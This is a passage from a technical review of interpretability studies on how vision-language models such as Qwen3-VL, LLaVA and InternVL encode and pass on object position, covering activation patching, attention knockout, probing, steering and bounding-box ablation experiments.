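Paired patching makes the image and the question tokens compete. If the question tokens hold a copy of the cup's position but the model gives more weight to the image, the test may not detect that copy. Salazar and colleagues used noise-image patching to look for such copies.

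Researchers run the model on the real image and save the question tokens' states at every layer. Then they run it with the same question on an image of random pixels, replacing the question tokens' states with the saved ones at every layer. The final token can still attend to the image tokens, but these contain nothing about the object. If the model gives the right answer, it must have got the object's position from the question tokens.

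The researchers tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with the real image and compared only the permitted answers. On photographs, the model recovered 95.8% of 1,897 localization answers, 94.9% of relation answers and 81.9% of recognition answers. On synthetic images, it recovered 100% for all three tasks. Replacing the noise with a plain black or white image barely changed the results for localization and relations, but raised recognition to 91.7%.

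The high figures for photographs agree with the paired test, which showed that the model normally relies on the question tokens there. The high figures for recognition and synthetic localization are more surprising, because the question tokens had not affected the answer in those tasks when they contradicted the image. The model evidently copies the shape and its position into the question tokens even when the answer doesn't depend on that copy.

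The knockout experiments had already suggested that a backup copy of the object's identity exists outside the image tokens. The noise-image test shows that the question tokens contain such a copy.

### Why the model answers "center"

In the noise-image test on synthetic localization, the restoration score was only 0.08, which seems inconsistent with the model recovering every answer.

Accuracy depends only on which of the words "top", "bottom", "left" and "right" has the highest probability, while the restoration score uses the probability of the correct word among all the words that the model could produce. Suppose that the correct word is "left", and the model gives "center" a probability of 0.90, "left" 0.04, and each of the other three directions less than 0.04. The answer counts as correct because "left" is the most probable of the four directions. But the restoration score is close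 to zero, because 0.04 is far below the probability that the model would give "left" with the real image.

With the saved question-token states and a noise image, the model's most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases and "right" in the other one. With the noise image alone, it was "now" every time. The inserted states therefore carried some information about position, and the correct direction was among the model's five most likely words in 295 cases. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the low score is an artefact of how they scored open answers.

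On the intact synthetic images, the model's first choice from its whole vocabulary was "center" in 184 cases, "left" in 108 and "right" in 108. It never chose "top" or "bottom", so its perfect accuracy on this task depends on restricting the answer to four words. The "left" and "right" answers must all be correct, because a word that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first among the four. The 184 "center" answers presumably belong to shapes at the top and bottom of the image. "Center" is a reasonable reply for these shapes because they are halfway between the left and right edges.

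The low score is more than an artefact, though. For 216 of the 400 images, the intact model chooses "left" or "right" from its whole vocabulary. With only the question tokens' states to go on, it did so once. Those states hold enough to rank the four directions correctly but not enough to produce the normal answer. This supports the result of the paired test, since the information that makes the model answer "left" on a synthetic image must come mostly from outside the question's words. (The noise image may also have weakened the signal, but it didn't do so for photographs, where the restoration score was 1.00.)

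When the prompt lists the four directions, which rules out "center" as a reply, the restoration score for synthetic localization rises from 0.08 to 0.80. The question tokens can then determine the answer almost as well as the real image does. The paired test still found the direct pathway with this prompt, so the weakness of the question tokens' copy is not the only reason the model follows the image.

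### What is used, what suffices and what is needed

Paired patching, noise-image patching and attention knockout can lead to different conclusions about the same model because they test different things. Paired patching tests which source the model uses when both are available. Noise-image patching tests whether the question tokens are sufficient on their own, and attention knockout tests whether the model depends on a particular link.

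When Qwen3-VL-4B names a shape on a white background, it doesn't use the question tokens or need their links to the image, yet their states are sufficient for a correct answer. A researcher who ran only the noise-image test might therefore conclude that the model recognizes shapes through the question text. When the model locates objects in photographs, it does use the question tokens, their states are sufficient for a correct answer, and it loses much of its accuracy when their links to the image are cut. Salazar and colleagues argue that researchers should combine the methods before describing a pathway, and their results support this.

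*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two types of patching. Inserting states from an intact run into a corrupted one tests which states are sufficient to restore the model's behaviour. Inserting corrupted states into an intact run tests which states are necessary for that behaviour. Noise-image patching is the first type. Paired patching is neither, because both runs use real images that the model can interpret, which keeps the model closer to normal operation.

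Each inserted state comes from an ordinary run, but no ordinary run has image tokens that place the cup on the left and question tokens that place it on the right. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched states often fall outside the range that a network normally produces. In its synthetic examples, such states could activate hidden pathways and still give exactly the result the researcher expected.

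*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Makelov and colleagues showed a patch can succeed through a normally dormant parallel pathway, and that Wu and colleagues questioned how common the problem is. Their exchange concerned patches to selected parts of a hidden state, while Salazar and colleagues replaced whole states. The same review notes that a patch's results become harder to interpret as the inserted states differ more from the originals. This gives the synthetic pairs, in which only one shape changes, an advantage over flipped photographs, in which everything in the scene changes sides.

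The paired test shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree, but it doesn't settle which source the model uses in a normal run, when they agree and both might contribute. Even when the answer follows the image in 200 of 200 trials, the question tokens could still contribute a little. The layer-by-layer scores make a large contribution from them unlikely for synthetic localization, since the scores measure probability and would register a shift too small to change the answer. For photographs, the 10% of answers that followed the image suggest that the direct pathway contributes somewhat.

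### The markers that nobody patched

A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of tests on the template markers between the question and the reply. Salazar and colleagues excluded these markers, and those around the image, from every patch and knockout so that each group of tokens would have a clear meaning.

As a result, the paired test doesn't fully separate the direct pathway from a route through the markers. Suppose a marker after the question collects the shape's position from the image and passes it to the final token. When the researchers replace the question tokens' states, the marker still gets the position from the original image, so the answer still matches that image. The test counts this as the direct pathway, even though the final token didn't get the position from an image token. In these results, "direct" therefore means only that the position didn't pass through the words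 of the question.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, offer evidence that such a route exists. They asked ten models "What is the main object in the image?" and looked for the text tokens that received the relevant visual information. To block a token, they replaced the image information that reached it with an average from 100 other photographs, which disturbs a model less than cutting the link.

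In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important tokens were the final one and parts of the word "ASSISTANT", which the template places before the reply. The researchers had already reduced the model to the attention heads that mattered most for the task. They then let only these tokens receive information from the photograph, while the words of the question received the average. The score for the correct object stayed at 97.7% of its previous value, and in the other nine models it stayed between 82% and 99%. The question's words contributed very little, which agrees with the paired test on recognition, but some of the information passed indirectly through the template.

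The experiment also gives some support to the idea that LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to name shapes in the knockouts because its question tokens need some general visual input to function. When Kim and colleagues gave those tokens an average image, the model could still name the object. This explanation is still a guess because the two studies used different images.

The markers around the image are another possible route. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, studied Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch to produce both images and text. In both, most of the visual information that reaches the text passes through the marker that ends the image. Blocking the text's attention to this one marker hurt performance more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision, the marker held little visual information, most of which was spread over many image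 tokens. LLaVA-OneVision is built on an existing language model, like the three families that Salazar and colleagues tested.

That makes the end-of-image marker an unlikely route for Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5, but nobody has tested it for localization. The marker comes before the question, so on a crowded photograph its state can't depend on which object the user will ask about. On an image with a single shape, that wouldn't matter, because there is only one position to store.

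For photographs, the template markers cast less doubt on the main conclusion. If the answer follows the states inserted at the question's words, the position came from those words, whether the final token read them directly or through a marker. The indirect route would also make the paired test consistent with the knockout, in which accuracy barely fell when Qwen3-VL-4B's final token couldn't read the question.

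*Ask Twice, Look Twice* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the question came after the image, preventing the answer position from reading the question in all 36 layers lowered accuracy on 250 pairs of yes/no questions by only 5.6 percentage points, from 58.8%. The paper attributes the small loss to the tokens between the question and the answer, which have already read the question and can pass its content on.

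Researchers could settle the matter by patching the template markers as a separate group. If the markers relay the position on synthetic images, inserting their states from the counterfactual run should change the answer at some depth. In the existing curves for recognition, the image tokens keep their influence deep into the network, so any marker that relays the object's identity must receive it late, shortly before the final token uses it.

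Salazar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested three tasks with one-word answers, so their evidence doesn't extend to captions or multi-step reasoning. They examined trained models, so they can't say how the two pathways arise during training. They also patched tokens in large groups. Patching every word of "Where is the cup in the image?" at once can't show whether the cup's position is stored at "cup" or at a later word, which attention heads put it there, or what form it takes in the hidden state.

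## Finding and altering the model's internal record of position

Researchers train simple classifiers to decode an object's position from individual hidden states, to find out which of the question's words stores the position and in what form. They then alter the decoded part of the hidden state and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. To check whether the state at "cup" contains the cup's position, they run the model on many images, save that state each time and label it with the true position. The probe computes a score for each possible position from the hidden state $h$:

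$$y = Wh + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ until the correct position usually gets the highest score. If the correct position also usually scores highest on new images, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ is enough to recover the position. Each row of $W$ is also a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along the row for "left", the higher its score for "left".

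Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict every image token's position in the grid, using 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In the image encoders, information about position was easy to decode in the early layers but had largely vanished by the last ones. In the language models, it was hard to decode at first and easiest around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The tokens at the four corners kept a strong position signal, which may help the language model detect where each row of patches ends.

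A successful probe shows that a state contains the position, but the model may not use that information. On synthetic images, for example, the question tokens held a copy of a shape's position that didn't determine the answer.

Steering tests whether the decoded information affects the answer. Researchers take a direction $d$ that stands for a position and add it to a hidden state during a run:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

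The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added direction. If adding the direction for "right" to the hidden state at "cup" makes the answer "right" more likely, the later layers respond to that direction. Any large change to a hidden state can disturb the answer, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length.

### Spatial IDs in the words for objects

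In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first looked for the tokens that hold information about position. They used COCO photographs with two labelled objects and asked spatial-relation questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" Their mirror-swap experiment applied a form of paired patching to a photograph and its mirror image, one layer at a time, and used a score much like the restoration score.

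Exchanging the image tokens' states had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while exchanging all the text tokens' states mattered more in later layers. In a new test, exchanging just the states of the words that name the objects changed the answer only within a narrow band of middle layers. Exchanging the states of the same number of other words, chosen at random, had little effect, although some information had spread to the tokens next to the object words.

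As a control, the researchers changed the colours of the photograph instead of mirroring it. The scores then ranged from about −20 to 20 with no clear pattern. Recolouring presumably hardly changes the probability of "left", so the score's denominator is close to zero.

The next step was to separate position from everything else in an object word's state. Kang and colleagues placed pictures of 55 objects, in pairs, on a four-by-four grid over random natural backgrounds, which gave 86,400 images. Let $h_o(i,j)$ be the state at the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$ of an $m$-by-$m$ grid. The spatial ID of that cell is

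$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\left(h_o(i,j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i',j'} h_o(i',j')\right)$$

The inner sum is the average state at a word such as "cup" over all the cup's positions. This average keeps what stays constant as the cup moves, including the word's meaning. Subtracting it leaves the part that depends on position, and averaging over $N$ objects removes whatever is specific to cups. The researchers calculate a separate set of IDs for each layer.

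Kang and colleagues used these IDs to calculate one direction for horizontal position and one for vertical position. In the middle layers, the 16 IDs form a rough grid when plotted along these two directions, and the state for the word "left" is closer to the IDs for the left side. In some models the two directions are strongly correlated, so those models may partly confuse horizontal and vertical position.

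The IDs also appear when the question isn't about position, as in "Is there an x or y in the image?" So a model seems to record where an object is whenever the question names it, which fits the noise-image result.

Kang and colleagues also offer a simplified account of how the IDs arise. Each image token's vector contains a code for its place in the grid, $\psi(i,j)$. If the word "cup" attends mainly to the patch that shows the cup, attention adds a transformed version of that patch's vector, including its position code, to the word's state. The averaging formula then leaves approximately

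$$\Delta(i,j) \approx M\left(\psi(i,j) - \bar{\psi}\right)$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix for the model and $\bar{\psi}$ is the average code. This is the first leg of the text-mediated pathway written as an equation. In three models, a version of $M$ limited to three independent directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in the IDs. That is only a measure of fit, because the researchers didn't test the matrix on positions left out of the calculation.

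### Reversing answers with spatial IDs

To test whether the IDs affect answers, Kang and colleagues added an ID to an object word's state and subtracted the ID for the mirrored position. On 100 COCO photographs, adding an ID from the left or right of the grid made the model more likely to answer with that side, whatever the correct answer was. The same intervention also shifted answers about whether two objects were near or far apart and whether one object stood between two others.

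They then tried to reverse the answers of 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as reversed if the correct word went from more likely than its opposite to less likely, or vice versa. The median share of reversed answers was about 64% with spatial IDs and 29.5% with random vectors of the same length.

The gap is large enough to show that the direction matters. But the 64% comes from the three layers where steering worked best in each model, with the random vectors tested at the same layers. The intervention was also very strong, because the researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own state. They say that subtracting the mirrored ID limits the total change, but IDs from opposite sides should point in roughly opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one would make the change larger. Random vectors reversed more than a quarter of the answers,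 which suggests that the intervention also disrupted the models generally.

Words other than the object words also carry or pass on some of the information about position. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, adding IDs to the object words reversed 72% of answers, and adding the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" in the question reversed 48%. The figures for LLaVA-7B were 46% and 26%. The object words are the most effective place to intervene in both models.

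The IDs also provide evidence about mistakes, unlike paired patching on correctly answered questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the positions stored at the object words were further from the objects' true positions when the answer was wrong. When Kang and colleagues inserted the correct IDs at the first layer of LLaVA, its accuracy on synthetic scenes rose by 13.4%. These models therefore seem to get many relation questions wrong because the positions stored at the question's words are already wrong.

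### Using a position to look something up

A model can also use a position as an intermediate step in answering a question about something else. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) showed Qwen2-VL-7B grids of coloured shapes with captions that described all but one of the shapes, and the model had to describe the remaining one. At the final token, that shape's position became clearest in the middle layers, around layer 19, and its colour and form became clearest later, in layers 23 to 27.

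The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible for each step by patching their outputs between images. One group, mainly in layers 18 to 21, computed the position of the shape missing from the caption. These heads attended mostly to the words describing the previous shape. A second group, mainly in layers 21 to 27, attended to the image tokens at the computed position and extracted the colour from them.

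To test the second step, Assouel and colleagues used four shapes in a two-by-two grid and the prompt "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". The score that an attention head gives a token depends on a vector derived from that token, called its key. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two places in the grid and used it to swap the position part of two shapes' keys, leaving the rest unchanged. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model named the other shape's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. The final token therefore used position to select which image tokens to read.

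In layers 5 to 15, position also appeared at the caption's words for the shapes. Some attention heads attended from those words to the image tokens of the shapes they described, and changing the information those tokens passed on in these layers changed the model's answer. The model apparently matches a word such as "star" to a star in the picture and stores the star's position at the word.

A single question can use both pathways. For "the color of the star is", the star's position passes through the text, and its colour then passes directly from the image to the final token. For "Where is the star?", the position is the whole answer, so the second step would be unnecessary. But the evidence for this sequence comes from one model and synthetic images, and the researchers didn't ask the model for the star's position.

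### Position in strips of image tokens

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, asked where the position information comes from. Most of their tests used synthetic images of three objects in a row or a column. A typical prompt was "The color of the square to the left of the green square is", where the answer is a colour and the square is identified by its position.

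The researchers trained probes on the image tokens entering the language model, using only the tokens that covered objects. With 90 training images and 30 test images, the probes identified each object's place in the order almost perfectly. They then applied the probes to the background tokens. When the objects were in a horizontal row, the probes also predicted "left" for the tokens above and below the left-hand square, so the predictions formed vertical strips across the image. When the objects were in a column, the strips were horizontal. The strips also appeared with photographs as backgrounds.

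The strips seem to result from how encoders represent position. Gemma-3-4B's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the start, and the strips are present before any attention. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder introduces position only through attention, and the strips develop over the first five to ten layers.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the model used the strips by patching them between images. Suppose the original image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second image shows them in reverse order. The researchers replace the red square's tokens in the original with the red square's tokens from the second image, and do the same for the blue square. Each side keeps its colour, but the inserted tokens carry position information from the opposite side. If the model relies on this information, its answer for the square to the left of green should change from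 red to blue.

The researchers found that patching only the tokens that covered the squares didn't reliably change the answer, but patching the whole strips switched it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a square covers two by two tokens and a strip is four tokens wide, so most of a strip is background. Patching the strips worked from the point where the image tokens enter the language model up to layer 24.

This result complicates attempts to find where a model records an object's position by blocking or altering only the object's own tokens. The background tokens may still indicate where the object is, so a model that stays accurate under such a test could still be reading the image directly. Salazar and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their knockouts and patches to all the image tokens.

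Cui and colleagues also tested whether the language model can infer the order itself. They replaced each square's tokens with those from an image containing only a square of the same colour, placed in the middle, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. In layers 11 to 20, patching only the tokens that covered the squares now changed the answer. The language model had apparently built its own, weaker record of the order at those tokens.

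This division of labour held in most of the five models they tested. In Qwen3-VL-8B, patching the strips worked only from the first layer of the language model onwards. This fits the model's design, which adds encoder features to the image tokens in its early layers. Pixtral-12B was a real exception, because its language model seemed to construct the order itself in layers 8 to 17. It answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

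### Amplifying the signal in photographs

Cui and colleagues couldn't make equally controlled pairs from ordinary photographs, so they tried to strengthen the position signal. They trained probes on objects in COCO photographs and added the probes' directions, multiplied by a strength between 1 and 15, to every image token. The questions were about relations, such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" A model had to answer correctly with the two options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of initially wrong answers that each intervention corrected.

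| Added direction | Choice of strength | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Best for each question | 40.2 | 54.5 |
| Position | Same for all questions | 26.8 | 42.6 |
| Random | Best for each question | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Random | Same for all questions | 7.7 | 13.1 |

The correction rates of 40% and 54% are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength for each question after seeing which one worked. When they chose the strength on one set of failures and tested it on another, the intervention corrected 22% to 38% of them, depending on the model and on whether the relation was horizontal or vertical. In the weakest case, horizontal relations in Gemma-3-4B, the position directions corrected nine of 41 failures, compared with seven for random directions.

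The intervention can also make correct answers wrong. At a strength of 6, it raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy over all 440 questions from 60.0% to 70.9%, but it raised Gemma-3-4B's only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because 18.5% of the answers Gemma had gotten right became wrong.

It is also unclear why the method works. According to the paper's formula, every image token receives the same addition, so the differences between tokens on the left and the right don't change at that point. Any benefit must come from how later layers process the shifted vectors. A direction trained on horizontal relations also corrected 33% of the vertical failures, close to the 35% corrected by a vertical direction. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for order, but it might also mean that the addition makes the model more responsive to position in general.

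### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kang et al. conclude that models reason from positions stored in the words for objects. Cui et al. conclude that position comes mainly from the encoder's signal in the image tokens, with a secondary contribution from the language model. Salazar et al. reply that the two groups studied different tasks, since Kang et al. asked about relations in photographs and Cui et al. asked for an attribute in controlled images. Salazar et al. class the attribute task as recognition.

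Part of the conflict can be resolved without this reply, because any position stored at "cup" has to come from the image tokens, so the strips can be the source of the spatial IDs. The secondary record that Cui and colleagues found in the language model is also at image tokens. They didn't patch the question's words, so their results don't show how those words compare with the image tokens.

The results are harder to reconcile on the depth at which the image tokens matter. In the mirror-swap experiment their influence faded after the middle layers, but in Qwen2-VL-7B the strips still affected the answer at layer 24. The difference in task could plausibly explain this. The final token can get an answer like "left" from the words, but it still has to get a colour from the image tokens, and Assouel and colleagues found that it uses position to select the right ones. The type of image is less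 likely to be the cause, since relations on synthetic images were also text-mediated in the paired tests.

However, "recognition" is a loose description of the task that Cui and colleagues used. A model can name the only shape in an image without searching, but to find the colour of the square to the left of the green one, it must first work out a spatial relation. Their patches changed the position used for that search and left the colours alone, so the results concern how the model selects an object more than how it recognises one.

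The task alone doesn't determine which route the model uses, either. Kang and colleagues ran another mirror-swap test in which two objects stayed in place but had opposite colours. In the middle layers, exchanging the states of the colour words in the prompt changed the answer, while exchanging those of the object's name did not. Information about an attribute can therefore pass through the text too, at least when the prompt contains the possible answers. Salazar and colleagues saw a similar shift when they listed the options for recognition.

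The amplification test can't distinguish the two pathways, because it changes the image tokens before either pathway begins. The altered signal reaches the final token whether that token reads the image directly or receives the information through the question's words, so an improvement is expected either way. The test uses questions about relations in photographs, as Kang and colleagues did, but that doesn't make its result evidence in favour of the image tokens.

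The same applies to edits inside the image encoder. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) edits the encoder's code for position in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 while keeping the image content fixed. It proposes that this code shapes the direction carried by the image tokens, and that the language model's middle layers then pass that direction to the answer. The paper does not test this whole chain, and it notes that its edits are compatible with a route through the text of the question.

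### Steering the position of a single object

None of these experiments steers a model's answer to a question like "Where is the cup in the image?" Kang et al. moved one object relative to another, while Cui et al. and Assouel et al. mostly used position to find a colour. The closest test is in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, where Wang and Xu (2026) showed ten models photographs and asked "In which quadrant is the [object]?", with the four quadrants listed as options A to D.

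For each quadrant, they averaged the hidden states at the object's name, using different images from the ones they tested. They then moved the state at that word from the average for the true quadrant towards the average for another:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\left(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}}\right)$$

When $\alpha$ was 5 and the prompt asked for only a letter, all ten models chose the target quadrant more often than they did with a random vector of the same length. At the layer where each model responded most, the difference ranged from 8 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B to 32.5 in Janus-Pro-7B. Changing the position along the wrong axis, or applying the right change at another content word, had almost no effect. The position recorded at the object's name therefore influences the answer even when the question concerns only one object.

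When the models wrote full answers, steering lowered accuracy by about 9 to 21 points in nine of the ten. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 74.2% to 53.6%. Some of that loss may be general disruption, because steering moved its answers to the intended wrong quadrant only 12.5 points more often than random vectors did. Janus-Pro-7B, which had responded most strongly in the first test, lost no accuracy, so a large effect on next-token scores doesn't guarantee an effect on the written answer.

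Wang and Xu also added the object word's direction to the final token. In InternVL3-8B, steering worked best at layer 12 for the object word and at layer 20 for the final token. The text-mediated pathway predicts this order, since the position should appear at the object word first and at the final token later. Janus-Pro-7B and the Gemma models didn't show the same clear shift.

These results support the text-mediated pathway for single objects in photographs, but they don't measure how much it contributes to a normal answer. Most answers didn't change to the target quadrant, perhaps because the model also got the position from the image tokens or other words, or because four average states describe position too crudely. The listed options may also have affected the answers.

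The studies also did not try steering the location of a single shape on a white background, a case where Qwen3-VL-4B followed the image in every paired trial. If the direct pathway supplies the answer in that case, a probe should still find the position at the shape's name, but changing it there should affect the answer much less than it does for a photograph.

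## How models produce bounding boxes

Most of the evidence on the two pathways comes from one-word answers. Other researchers have studied localization by asking models for bounding boxes, which take several steps to generate and require much more precision. Their experiments show which image tokens and attention heads a box depends on, but have not yet established which pathway supplies it.

### A box as a series of numbers

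*Readout ≠ Recovery* (Juanico, 2026) tests Qwen3-VL-4B on detecting a named object in a COCO photograph. The model's answer for a spoon might contain the numbers 357, 216, 708 and 549. The first two give the top left corner of the box and the last two the bottom right, on the model's scale from 0 to 1000. According to *LOCUS* (2026), Shikra and the Qwen-VL family write coordinates as plain numbers, while Kosmos-2, Florence-2 and PaliGemma use special location tokens.

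A single wrong digit can greatly reduce intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the four numbers above are exactly right, so the spoon's box is 351 units wide. If the model writes 457 for the left edge and gets the rest right, its box covers 251/351 of the true one and the IoU is 0.72. If it writes 557, the IoU drops to 0.43, which fails even the lenient threshold of 0.5, although the model has clearly found the spoon.

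Schaumlöffel and colleagues average the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a box with an IoU of 0.72 scores two thirds of a point. A model that scores 35% on this measure may well have found the object in more than 35% of the photographs.

The model writes the numbers in order, and *CoME-VL* (2026) expresses this as a product of probabilities. Leaving out the markers around the box, and with $I$ for the image and $T$ for the question, it is

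$$p(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 \mid I, T) = p(x_1 \mid I, T)\; p(y_1 \mid I, T, x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid I, T, x_1, y_1)\; p(y_2 \mid I, T, x_1, y_1, x_2)$$

Producing a bounding box differs from answering "left" mainly in that the reply spans several tokens. The final input token predicts only the start of the reply, which may be just a bracket, and later positions predict the rest. The direct pathway could therefore operate at several positions. A model that has written 357 for the left edge can also use that number to help work out the right edge, but it has to keep track of which coordinate and digit it is writing. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hi-Token* that coordinate tokens often leave the axis and place value implicit.

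One result suggests that the model has not computed the complete box when it starts writing the coordinates. In *Jag*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict all four coordinates at once from the last input token of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was more than 60 points lower when they trained only this network than when they trained the language model with it. So the token's state doesn't normally hold the box in a form that a small network can easily read. The box could still be present at other tokens or in earlier layers, since a state in the last layer mainly serves to predict the next word.

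### Removing the object's image tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of bounding boxes, using InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They started with COCO's validation photographs, corrected the labels, and dropped objects that were very small, very large, or not the only one of their kind in the picture. Then they made a copy of each photograph with the object digitally removed. They kept only cases where all three models recognised the object in the original and missed it in the copy, which left 2,248 objects that the models couldn't guess from the surroundings. The prompt was "Please provide the bounding box coordinates of the {class}."

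Their first method was token ablation. Just before the image tokens entered the language model, the researchers replaced some of them with an average vector computed from a large set of other photographs. The replacements kept the same places in the sequence but contained no information specific to the picture. In other runs, the researchers shuffled tokens instead. The table gives the localization score in percent.

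| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Replace the object's interior | 31.7 | 43.7 | 72.4 |
| Replace the whole object | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Replace the object and a one-token margin | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Replace random tokens (8% in LLaVA, 16% in InternVL) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 70.5 |
| Shuffle tokens within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
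| Shuffle all image tokens | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The object's tokens make up about 8% of the image in LLaVA. Replacing them ruins the predicted box, while replacing the same number of random tokens has little effect. However, replacing the object's tokens also makes the models much worse at naming the object. LLaVA-7B's naming score falls from 58.1% to 19.4%, and InternVL's from 83.3% to 33.2%. A model will draw a bad box whether it can't locate the object or can't detect it at all, so the ablation doesn't show which kind of information was lost.

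Replacing only the tokens in an object's interior leaves a rim one token wide, which is nearly enough for the model to produce an accurate box. This makes sense because a box depends only on the object's outermost points. But an object two tokens across has no interior to replace, so the test leaves small objects unchanged, which inflates the average.

InternVL relies more on its thumbnail of the whole image than on the tiles to determine an object's position. Replacing the object's tokens in the thumbnail lowered the localization score by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points when the tokens were replaced in the tiles.

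*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that the object's own tokens are important. The researchers added noise to an image, restored one token at one layer of the image encoder, and measured how much this repaired the match between the image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". In CLIP, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the target was only 0.062. In six larger models, the average correlations were between about −0.02 and 0.09. The researchers conclude that influential tokens often lie outside the target.

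Their experiment restores a single token, whereas the ablations by Schaumlöffel and colleagues remove all of the object's tokens. It also intervenes inside the encoder, where information still passes between patches, and it measures the similarity between image and text instead of having a model produce a bounding box.

Kumar S and colleagues also use an odd measure of overlap, the IoU between a single patch and the whole target box. This is tiny even for a patch that lies entirely inside the box. If the box covers 20 patches, such a patch scores 1/20, or 0.05. One of their examples of a poorly aligned token has an overlap of 0.049, so it could be in the middle of the target. The measure also mixes overlap with object size when a correlation includes objects of different sizes.

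Some of their influential tokens don't touch the target at all, and those can't be an artifact of the measure. They may hold information about the picture as a whole. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens whose vectors are unusually large, which researchers suspect hold this kind of information, and LLaVA-7B's localization score fell only from 35.3% to 35.1%. Such tokens may help a model match a picture to a phrase without contributing much to a box.

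### The object as a container

The next experiment made the object larger without changing its content. The researchers copied random tokens from inside the object into the ring of tokens around it, so that a dog might gain a border made of pieces of ear and paw. With one added ring, the model's boxes best matched the true box enlarged by one token, and with two rings they best matched the true box enlarged by two.

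Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe a process they call containerization, in which the model groups the tokens that belong to the object and draws the box around the region they fill. In their account, how the tokens are arranged inside that region mostly doesn't matter.

The enlarged boxes also suggest that, when the model produces a box, a token's place in the language model's input matters more than any position code from the encoder. A token copied from the middle of the dog to its edge still carries whatever the encoder recorded about the middle, yet the model treats it as part of the edge. In the colour questions of Cui and colleagues, by contrast, the encoder's signal was the main source of position.

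Shuffling tests the claim about arrangement more directly, and the table shows that only the two LLaVA models pass. They lose at most 1.8 points when the tokens within the object are shuffled. InternVL loses 34.9 points, almost half of its score, while its ability to name the object barely changes (83.2% against 83.3%). Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the drop as slight compared with a full shuffle, which understates it for InternVL.

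One possible reason for the difference is precision. InternVL's image tokens cover larger squares, so the model can place an edge exactly only if it uses the content of the edge token to judge how much of that square the object fills. Shuffling moves that content into the object's interior. LLaVA's boxes are looser even without shuffling, so it has less precision to lose. Scores at each threshold would help test this, since a loss of fine detail should lower them most at 0.9. Whatever the reason, the container account describes LLaVA well but covers only part of what InternVL does.

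### Correct relations with a missing box

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs the bounding boxes of two objects, at least internally, before it can identify the spatial relation between them. They used 614 staged photographs from the What's Up collection, most of which show two household objects. They replaced the tokens of one object at a time and asked for bounding boxes and, separately, for the spatial relation, with four options.

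In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the target object's tokens cut the score for its box from 84.5% to 19.6%. Accuracy on the relation fell from 96.1% to 94.8%, compared with 95.4% after replacing the same number of random tokens. Also replacing a one-token margin around the target cut the box score to 2.6% and relation accuracy to 89.7%.

The results for the two LLaVA models are much less informative. LLaVA-7B got 24.8% of the relations right with its tokens intact, about what guessing among four options would give. Its accuracy stayed there under every ablation because it was already at chance. LLaVA-13B's results are only somewhat more informative, since it started at 40.2%.

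Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs coarse information about the objects' layout but not their exact boundaries. The Qwen result supports this but does not show where the coarse information comes from. The encoder has already mixed information between patches by the time the researchers replace the target, so neighbouring tokens may still contain evidence that something was there. The other object also remains, and if it is on the right of a photo framed to include both, the missing one was probably on the left.

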